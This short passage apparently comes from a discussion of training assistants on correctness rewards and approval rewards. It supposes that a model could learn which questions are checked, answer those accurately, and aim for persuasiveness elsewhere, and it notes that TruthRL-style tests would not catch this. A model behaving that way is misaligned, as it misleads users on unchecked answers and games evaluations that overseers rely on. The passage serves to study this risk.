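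Many assistants will therefore learn from both kinds of reward, correctness where a check exists and approval elsewhere. A capable model might remain accurate on unchecked questions. It might instead learn to recognize which questions are checked, and answer those carefully while trying to be persuasive on the rest. The tests of TruthRL and the binary reward cannot show which happens, because they score the model only on questions that a checker can mark.
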